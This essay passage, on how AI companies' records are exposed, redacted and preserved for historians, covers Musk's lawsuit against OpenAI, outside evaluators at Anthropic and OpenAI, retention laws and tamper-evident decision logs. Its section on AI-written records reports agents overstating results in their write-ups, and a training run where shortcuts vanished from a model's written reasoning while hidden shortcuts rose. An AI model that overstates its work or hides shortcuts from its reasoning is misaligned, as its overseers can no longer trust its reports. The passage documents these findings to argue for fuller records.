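Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its original purpose as a nonprofit. Before an American civil trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery, so the case exposed papers that neither side would have published voluntarily.

Some of them damaged Musk. He testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", and his lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email in which Musk told a colleague that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Before he left in 2018, he also sought control of a new for-profit arm, with 51 per cent of the shares and most of the board seats. As with Newman's letters about Colossus, a message written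 at the time contradicted a participant's account years later.

In a 2017 diary entry, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. Musk's lawyers presented this as an admission. OpenAI replied in January 2026 that the lawyers had taken the entries out of context, and published longer extracts. Brockman had been privately thinking through several possible deals, so the entry is weak evidence of what he finally decided. The diary is still unusually valuable because he wrote it for himself, before he knew how the company would turn out.

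In a recorded pretrial deposition, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said under oath that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. OpenAI's board of directors had dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", but the company rehired him within days. Murati's testimony gives outsiders a specific example of what a colleague considered a lack of candour, but it is one person's account of a conversation, and she now runs another AI company. A memo from the lawyers or the safety board could confirm or refute it.

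A jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman too late, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No court ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed its mission or which witnesses had told the truth, so it would be a mistake to treat the verdict as a finding about the company's past.

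Litigation also affects which documents become public. Lawyers ask for documents that bear on their claims, and Musk's claims concerned money, control and promises. The case exposed much about how the founders dealt with each other but very little about how the company trained its models. Each side then chose the passages that helped it. Messages to lawyers usually stay privileged, courts can seal trade secrets, and a settlement before trial might have kept most of the papers private. Engineers and junior researchers appear mainly where they dealt with an executive. Court records may therefore lead historians of AI to focus on a few famous founders, much as the censor's rules led historians of the bomb to focus on physicists.

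### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can see technical material that a lawsuit about money would not reveal. Until recently, the companies controlled what assessors could publish. In contract extracts from November 2025, OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything and treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. Anthropic could veto a METR review as late as October 2026.

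That autumn both companies offered more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic has therefore given a METR team "employee-like access" and lets METR publish its own conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the detailed terms and adds that the team has six members. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

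| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and tools, roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, with agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Company's power over publication | No veto; can require redactions in narrow, preset categories | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
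| What assessors may say about redactions | What kind of material is missing and whether the cuts are justified | How the cuts affect the conclusions | Whether the cuts meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The rule against cutting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is the opposite of Colonel Haywood's 1947 instruction to classify papers that might lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. A company could still call an embarrassing fact confidential for some other reason, so the assessors' right to describe the effect of redactions is important. It lets them warn readers when a conclusion rests on evidence that has been withheld.

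Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation will publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's answers. Transluce takes no payment and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will therefore have a fuller account than the public. A ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap in the public record, because these models may include OpenAI's most capable systems.

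Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement omits the pledge and instead mentions a weaker commitment made under a White House accord. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

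Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were most concerned about limits on assessors' contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

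Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents an assessor from reporting rumours as fact, but it also means that an employee's account of a decision may reach the public only in a form OpenAI has endorsed, even when a historian would most want to know how the employee's account differs from the company's. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

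### What the redactions hid

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on the missing evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had access to the private version. They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in this instance the redactions made the company look better. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it let METR report this and made no redactions to the review.

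In November METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The study may have begun under different terms.

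METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Historians often change their minds by rereading old evidence, as Wellerstein did with Truman's journal, but they can't do this with METR's study unless they can see the evidence METR saw.

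METR's earlier work has produced other documents that historians will want. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from Anthropic's public report of February 2026, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, it also assessed the redactions, including their scope and the reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was based on private reports that METR wrote for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. If the private reports survive, historians will be able to compare them with the public one to see what each company held back.

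Companies also decide who gets to assess them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute that tests AI systems. An assessment that never takes place produces no report, so counting redactions would not reveal this gap in the record.

### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

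The oldest kind of dispute in this history, over who had an idea first, has already arisen in AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a famous prize problem concerns whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid to infinite speed.

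Live Science reported the dispute over credit that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

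These statements do not quite contradict each other. Somebody at OpenAI could have heard which method Buckmaster was using without seeing any of his work, and in mathematics a hint about which method succeeds can save months. The computer check settles whether the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, that the equations can break down with no outside force. This shows how far they had got by then, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in September.

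Four sets of records could narrow the question:

- Buckmaster and Alpöge's dated drafts and messages would show when they had the method and whom they told.
- OpenAI's internal messages would show whether anyone there had heard about it before the agents started work.
- The instructions to the agents, and the agents' logs, would show whether a person suggested the method or the agents arrived at it themselves.
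- Records of what went into the model's training, and when, would test the claim about Buckmaster's prompts.

The agents' logs would probably be the most useful evidence, and no earlier dispute had anything like them. Nobody recorded Ulam's thoughts in early 1951, but an AI company can keep every step its agents wrote down. If the method appears in the first instruction, a person supplied it. OpenAI's case is much stronger if the method emerges after thousands of failed attempts, although the model might still have picked up a clue in training.

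OpenAI holds most of these records, and Anthropic may hold some of Alpöge's. The companies are rivals with an interest in the outcome, so an examiner both accept would be more convincing than extracts either one chose. GCHQ's claim to public-key cryptography became much stronger once historians found support for it in the NSA's files, which GCHQ had not selected.

### Company secrecy and state secrecy

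Companies keep secrets less well than governments do. Britain's codebreakers all worked for one employer, and the law bound them to secrecy for life. AI researchers move between competing companies and start new ones, taking what they know with them. Musk and Murati both testified about OpenAI while running other AI companies, and Buckmaster's co-author works for one of OpenAI's rivals. If one company exaggerates its part in a discovery, people elsewhere often know enough to object and have a reason to do so. Leaked documents exposed the exit agreements while most of the people involved were still working in the industry. Brockman's diary became public less than nine years after he wrote the entry about Musk, whereas the codebreakers waited almost thirty years to mention their work at all.

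Competition makes testimony unreliable too, because a company has reasons to hide its faults and its rivals have reasons to exaggerate them. Companies also have a motive for secrecy that can last longer than a wartime government's. A government could release much of its wartime material once the enemy had surrendered, but commercial competition has no comparable end, and a training method may remain useful to competitors for years.

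Some of the companies' restrictions expire. One clause in OpenAI's contract extracts ended an assessor's duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, far sooner than the 25 years after which classified American records are normally declassified. But the clause excluded trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, so confidentiality for the most important technical information has no fixed end date, much like that for restricted data on nuclear weapons. The clause also only allows the assessor to speak and does not require OpenAI to publish anything.

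On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR study. The company had no duty to disclose it and refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

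Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping the material out of print but said Anthropic could still show the committee a copy in confidence, and he asked for one by 11 December. Governments have made similar arrangements for their own secrets, for example with the intelligence committees of the US Congress.

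Macmillan withheld Penney's full report on the Windscale fire too, but it eventually became public under the thirty-year rule. No such rule applies to the unredacted METR study. If Anthropic does not release it, historians may have to depend on another lawsuit to see it.

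## Keeping documents, logs and models for later historians

A rule that opens files after thirty years helps only if somebody has kept them, and AI companies decide for themselves what happens to most of theirs. Laws in Europe and the United States now require companies to keep certain safety documents for five or ten years, and Anthropic has promised to keep its models for as long as the company exists. Historians would need much more than this, most of which has only been proposed so far.

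### What companies have to keep

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to keep the documentation up to date. Enforcement begins in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* does not specify how long developers must keep the documentation. However, Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a European representative, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

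Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to keep the latest and earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after release (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Its signatories agree to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

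California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Act lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that they must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act has an almost identical clause, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

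| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Law, in force | Current technical documentation | None stated |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Voluntary | Earlier versions of the documentation | 10 years from release |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Descriptions of architecture, tests and safeguards | 10 years from release |
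| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Records of serious incidents | 5 years |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |

The AI Act also requires documents about AI systems in high-risk uses to be kept for ten years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows, but the first high-risk rules apply only from December 2027.

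American lawmakers have considered longer periods. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. An earlier version of the New York law applied a similar rule to auditors' reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states instead adopted a fixed period of five years, so a company could delete the full text of a safety report while customers are still using the model.

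### Why safety documentation is not an archive

Developers keep these documents to satisfy a regulator. Under the transparency chapter, signatories are asked to retain them "as evidence of compliance". A compliance file describes the model the company released and the safeguards it chose, but a historian also wants to know about the safeguards it rejected, the models it abandoned and the people who disagreed.

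The closest thing to a historical record is the Model Report, which signatories of the safety chapter give to the EU's AI Office when they release a model. In it, companies must explain how they decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Office gets unredacted access unless national security law requires redactions. But the code does not require companies to say who inside the company objected. Signatories must also keep track of their "key decisions" about risk, but they need not keep this material in one place, and the ten-year rule does not clearly apply to it.

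Retention periods of five or ten years are short compared with the decades for which these programmes stayed secret. Under a five-year rule, Bletchley could have burnt Newman's 1943 letters about Colossus in 1948, and historians would have had nothing to check Flowers's memories against. Under a ten-year rule, GCHQ could have thrown out Ellis's 1970 proof in 1980.

None of these rules sets a date for opening the files to the public. California and New York both exempt companies' incident reports to the state from public records requests, along with summaries of the risks from models that only staff use. The EU rules are slightly more promising because the AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which generally opens its historical archives after thirty years under a 1983 regulation. Some Model Reports might therefore become public in the 2050s. But the Commission can withhold papers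 for longer to protect commercial interests, and a company may give the Office access to a report without handing over a copy.

The American rules probably do not cover the unredacted METR study that Byrne requested. California's clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, but METR, which is not a developer, published this one.

### Messages that disappear

The argument behind a decision is now mostly in chat messages, which people can set to delete automatically. Messages usually vanish because someone chose that setting or left it unchanged. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* reports that US Cabinet officials discussed military plans on the encrypted app Signal and that the British Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, used disappearing WhatsApp messages. Organisations can buy software that captures messages, even from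 some encrypted apps, if they set up staff devices to allow it.

American judges have criticised Google, which develops the Gemini models, for failing to keep internal messages, though in antitrust cases that were not about AI. For years the company's chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. In a case brought by Epic Games, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had failed to do this because it left employees to decide which chats to save. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no penalty because a penalty would not have changed his view of the company's liability.

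Those rulings help historians only incidentally, because the duty to preserve starts when a lawsuit becomes likely and covers only evidence relevant to it. A company that expects no lawsuit can generally delete its chats every night.

For about 200 years, US presidents could do as they liked with their papers, until Congress made the records public property in 1978. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared that law unconstitutional, arguing that Congress could not preserve the records "merely for the sake of posterity". The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff, the National Security Council and the President's advisers to comply with the law while the case continues.

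The government appealed. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports the government's argument that keeping the records is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking frankly. At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the President's authority over his papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

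AI companies could make the same argument about frankness. But John Bellinger, a legal adviser to George W. Bush's National Security Council, told NPR that he and his colleagues had sometimes requested President Clinton's papers because they needed to know what Clinton had told foreign leaders. New managers at an AI company may likewise need to know why their predecessors released a model or held one back.

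### What a preserved model can show

When a company retires a model that ran only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer test it. Vale, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, fears that the modern history of AI is already disappearing in this way. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but want developers and policymakers to find ways of retiring models that preserve the technology and let scientists keep comparing versions. Wiegert (2025), in *Preserving AI*, summarises a related appeal by Thomas Padilla in *Inside Higher Ed*. Archivists know how to save books and websites, but AI systems change constantly and their workings are hidden.

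In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models that staff use heavily but the public never sees. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The company will keep them for at least as long as it exists. Before retiring a model, staff will interview it about its development and use, and file the transcript with their own analysis.

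This is company practice, and Anthropic could change it. It leaves out models that the company trained and then dropped, and does not specify who would take the weights if Anthropic closed. Keeping weights also does not mean letting people use them. Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 3, a popular older model, from its usual shutdowns, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* found no similar promise for later models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

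Keeping an AI model ready for people to use is a bigger obstacle than storing it, because it costs more. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while the US National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection in 2024. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number on offer.

With the weights, a researcher could rerun an old safety test or check whether a model had an ability that its developer denied. To reproduce what users saw, the researcher also needs the software that ran the model, the standing instructions the company gave it, the tools it could use and the filters on its output. Even then the answers will vary, because, as the digital historian Dan Cohen points out, language models answer the same question slightly differently each time. Cohen asks whether scholars who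 used a model need to preserve it as well as a transcript. Historians often need both, since a transcript records only what the model wrote on one occasion and they can use the weights to find out what else it might have written.

A model's weights cannot show why people made decisions about it. Anyone can still run GPT-2, but that does not settle OpenAI's argument with Brundage over why the company was so cautious with it. Interviews with retiring models will not help much either. A model normally has no record of its past conversations, let alone of the meetings about it, so its answers come from its training and whatever the interviewer supplies.

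### When AI systems write the record

AI agents now run experiments and write the reports on them, and those reports can be as misleading as a memoir. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated what they had done. A historian with only the write-ups would give the agents too much credit.

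Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, but training can make that record less complete. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved far more than it had.

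Companies therefore need to keep the raw log of what an agent did, along with its reasoning and its summary. A useful log records the instructions people gave the agent, the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results, with the time of each. It should also identify the model and any known faults in its training. Without Google's admission, a later reader would not know to put less trust in the reasoning from that run.

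Nobody will read most of these logs, so summaries remain necessary. Deciding which of the hundreds of millions of logs to keep is difficult. If a company keeps only what its current filters flag as important, it will lose whatever they miss. Anthropic's first search for security incidents, for example, missed one. It would be better to keep everything from major training runs, disputed discoveries and serious incidents, plus a random sample of the rest. The EU's safety chapter already calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is too few for a historian, but random selection stops the company from picking its best examples.

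People may also be too ready to throw away AI-written material. *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to destroy documents they believed an AI had written than ones they thought were original. The effect was modest, but in an AI company a machine-written log may be the only record of how a person or an AI made a discovery.

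### Recording one release decision

A decision log would preserve what the safety documents leave out. No law requires a log of this kind. Suppose that a company plans to release a model in June, and that its own rules forbid release if the model can break into 8 or more of 20 practice computer systems. The log might contain these entries:

- **4 May:** A tester reports that the model broke into 6 systems, and attaches the raw logs.
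- **11 May:** An engineer gives the model more time and it breaks into 9. He recommends waiting a month.
- **13 May:** The head of safety replies that few attackers could afford that much computing time. She suggests releasing the model in June with extra monitoring.
- **15 May:** The chief executive approves the release and explains why he rejected the delay.
- **3 August:** The tester adds what the monitoring has found since.

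The published safety report might give only the model's score of 6 in the standard test. That would be accurate, but readers would not learn that there had been anything to argue about.

Each person writes and signs their own entry, so a manager cannot soften an objection by summarising it. Authors mark any passage that an AI drafted. Nobody can edit an old entry, though anyone can add a correction. Murati's testimony that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice would be far easier to check if the lawyers had written their own entry.

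Readers will also want proof that nobody rewrote the log later. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can supply it:

1. Software attaches a long random number to each entry and puts both through a function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short entry, such as "approved", and testing the guess.
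2. The software combines this fingerprint with a running fingerprint of all the earlier entries. If someone later removes or reorders an entry, the running fingerprint no longer matches.
3. The company sends the running fingerprint to an outside archive the same day, and the archive notes when it arrived.

Years later, anyone with the log can recalculate its fingerprint and compare the result with the archive's copy. If the archive has to withhold an entry, it can release that entry's fingerprint in its place, and readers can still check the other entries. GCHQ's retyped papers on public-key cryptography would have met less suspicion in 1997 if an outsider had held such a fingerprint since 1973.

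A fingerprint proves only that the text existed by a certain date and has not changed since, so the entries could still be false. A dishonest company could also prepare two logs, file fingerprints for both and later produce the more flattering one. The archive can prevent this deception by accepting only one numbered log for each decision and keeping the text as well as the fingerprint.

The text would go to the archive as an embargoed deposit. A university or national library could hold it in encrypted form, with the key divided between the company, the library and an independent trustee so that any two of them could unlock it. Adi Shamir published a method for dividing keys this way in 1979. The company could not then block the opening by itself, and the library could not read the log early on its own. The library could not check the encrypted deposit either, so an assessor working inside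 the company would have to confirm that it is the log staff actually used.

The deposit agreement would name the events that open the log:

- Ten years pass after the release. By then most of the participants will have changed jobs, but historians can still question them.
- An official inquiry starts into a serious incident involving the model. Its investigators can read the log at once, in confidence.
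- The company quotes from the log in public. The rest of the entries on that decision then open too, so that the company cannot publish only the extracts that suit it.

If the company closes, its part of the key passes to the trustee and the ten-year date does not change. An independent reviewer, like the council that advises on British government files, could keep dangerous technical passages closed for another five years at a time, and would give its reasons.

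Other records call for different holders and dates:

| Record | Position now | Proposed holder | Proposed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents, unredacted | Law or voluntary code, 5 to 10 years | The company, then an archive instead of deletion | 20 years after release |
| Decision log | Proposal only | The company and an outside archive | 10 years, or an earlier trigger |
| Agents' raw logs from major runs | Company's choice | The company, with fingerprints at the archive | To an agreed examiner in a dispute; to researchers after 10 years |
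| Model weights | Company practice at Anthropic | The company, then a secure public body if it closes | When an independent review finds the model safe to share |
| Messages about major decisions | Company's choice, unless a lawsuit is likely | The company, then an archive | 25 years |

### Objections to the log and the deposit

A company's lawyers would probably be the first to oppose the log. If the model in the example later helped someone attack a hospital, anyone suing the company would use the engineer's entry of 11 May as key evidence. An embargo would not prevent this, because it is an agreement between the company and the library, and a court can order either of them to produce the text. The company might still be better off with the log. The engineer could testify without it, and the log would also contain the reasons for overruling him, written before anyone knew about the attack.

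Legislators could restrict the use of logs in lawsuits, as American law does for cockpit voice recordings. They would have to exclude test results from this protection, or companies would keep damaging facts out of court by putting them in the logs. That would bring back Colonel Haywood's policy of hiding documents that might lead to legal claims.

Privacy is easier to manage in a log than in an email archive. Scientific American notes that personal messages and medical bills often sit in the same folders as the files researchers want, which makes archives reluctant to open any of them. A log written for one purpose should contain little personal material, and staff can leave out users' conversations, though they should include their own names. Many accounts still don't name the women who wired Colossus, and removing junior employees' names from the log to protect them would repeat that mistake.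 An employee with a good reason for anonymity could appear under a pseudonym until the log opens.

A deposit would attract thieves if it contained weights or training methods. According to the EU's safety chapter, one kind of attacker developers should expect is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. Few libraries could keep out such a team, which is why the company would keep the weights and send the library only their fingerprints. The log is small enough to store on a drive with no network connection. Encryption may weaken over the years, so the library would have to renew it. The most sensitive technical details should probably stay with the company as long as they are useful to an attacker.

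The log would cost little to store, but the messages and raw logs would need years of work. Archivists have to convert old files to new formats without altering their contents. Careless conversion apparently caused errors in the Jeffrey Epstein emails released by the US Justice Department, so archivists should keep the original beside each converted copy. Somebody also has to review the files before releasing them. Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the US National Archives, told Scientific American that people requesting government records sometimes wait more than a decade for a complete response. Software can help by flagging sensitive passages. Canning and Jaillant (2025), in *AI to review government records*, add that archivists need to be involved early, so that organisations identify important digital records before anyone deletes them. A company could reduce the work by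 deciding at the start of a project what to keep.

The objection that people will censor themselves if their records are kept for historians has no good answer. People who know that strangers will read their words may write with those readers in mind, or decide matters by phone and log only the result. Others may record objections they do not hold, in case something goes wrong. A long embargo should help, but people will not write as frankly in an official log as Brockman did in his diary.

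For that reason the log cannot replace ordinary messages. A company could switch off automatic deletion for everyone working on a major release and keep those messages under the longer embargo. Similarly, the US National Archives lets agencies keep senior officials' email accounts permanently and delete most others after some years. An AI company that copied this exactly would keep its founders' messages and lose those of its engineers, so it should choose accounts by project rather than rank.

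## Interviews and historians with inside access

An interviewer can ask an engineer about things his log entry may leave out, such as the argument that came before it and why he gave in. Flowers's recollections of Colossus show how far testimony can differ from the documents, but interviewers can reduce the problem by starting early and preparing from the files. Some organisations also let a historian read their secret files, usually on the condition that they see what the historian writes before anyone else does.

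### How to record an oral history

The Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) starts with the choice of an archive, because someone has to preserve the recording and enforce any limits on access. The interviewer then studies the person and the events, explains what the project is for and who might use the interview, and gets the interviewee's consent. During the recording, the interviewer asks open questions and follows up on superficial answers. The interviewee can refuse to discuss a subject.

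After an interview, the interviewee normally checks a transcript. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), they may correct mistakes, add explanations, delete passages or close the whole interview until a set date. These rights protect people, but they also let interviewees remove embarrassing admissions. *Oral History Interview*, a guide that describes US Navy practice, treats the corrected transcript as the primary source. If the archive also keeps the unedited recording, even under a longer embargo, historians can eventually see what the interviewee changed.

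The interviewer should also compare the answers with the files while the interviewee can still respond. It is best to ask for an unaided account before showing the document, since a person who has just read a memo may repeat it and believe they remember it. Randell could not check Flowers's answers against Newman's letters in 1975 because the letters were still closed. In the *Tommy Flowers* exchange, Haigh was struck by how often people assume that participants' statements are the most reliable evidence, even when made forty or fifty years after the events.

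### What time and retelling do to memory

In June 1973 John Dean, formerly President Nixon's White House counsel, described his conversations with Nixon to the Senate committee investigating Watergate. The public then learned that Nixon had taped those conversations. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser published a comparison of Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings. Dean got almost none of the wording right for a meeting held only nine months before he testified, and he exaggerated his own importance. But he was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon was part of it.

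People can also be wrong about the basic facts of their own experience. The morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students write down how they had heard the news. More than two and a half years later they asked 44 of them again, and 11 got every main detail wrong. Many were confident in their new versions, and seeing their original answers did not bring back the old memories.

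William Hirst and colleagues followed Americans' memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001 for ten years. People did most of their forgetting in the first year, and after that their accounts changed little. They tended to repeat mistakes about how they had heard the news, but were more likely to correct mistakes about the attacks themselves, probably because news coverage kept reminding them of the facts. Veterans of a secret programme have no such coverage, so a veteran's story may be wrong even if it is the same in every interview.

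Retelling can change a memory too. In experiments that Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh published in 2000, students read a story and then retold it with a slant, for instance as a complaint about one of the characters. When the researchers later asked for a neutral account, the students remembered more of the details that fitted the slant and made more errors in the same direction. These were short stories about strangers, so the effect on memories of a whole career is uncertain. But a founder who has told the company's story on dozens of podcasts may well be a less reliable witness than an engineer who has never been interviewed.

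### The bomb's official historians

Richard Hewlett became the historian of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1957, with access to records that outsiders could not see. At his suggestion, the commission set up a historical advisory committee in February 1958, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Commission's Historical Advisory Committee*. *In Memoriam* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how Hewlett found a locked safe in a basement that turned out to hold Bush and Conant's files on the creation of the bomb. In 1962, Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published *The New World*, which covers the years up to 1946.

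Wellerstein uses Hewlett's books constantly but often disagrees with them. Hewlett could not always cite his sources precisely, because many were classified or kept inside the commission. When Wellerstein locates one of these documents, he often finds that Hewlett only paraphrased it and presented its account as fact. He also thinks Hewlett wrongly assumed that officials always had sensible reasons for their decisions. He attributes this trust in officials partly to an older style of history.

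Censors did more damage to the second volume, *Atomic Shield*, which covers 1947 to 1952. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Howard Morland wrote that he had found the book unreadable in 1978, when he was trying to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. It described the expansion of the bomb factories without explaining the essential parts of what they made. After the government declassified that information in 1980, Morland asked Hewlett whether he would revise the book. Hewlett said he was done with nuclear bombs, so the censored text remained the official history.

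Officials can also use access to influence what a historian writes about. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, used classification rules to force Hewlett to write a book about the nuclear navy with Rickover at its centre. Barton Hacker, who wrote an official history of radiation safety, told Wellerstein that his security clearance rarely got him anything he couldn't have learned from outside, but caused endless trouble when he tried to publish anything unflattering. Some bureaucrats objected to his "editorializing", which he took to mean drawing conclusions.

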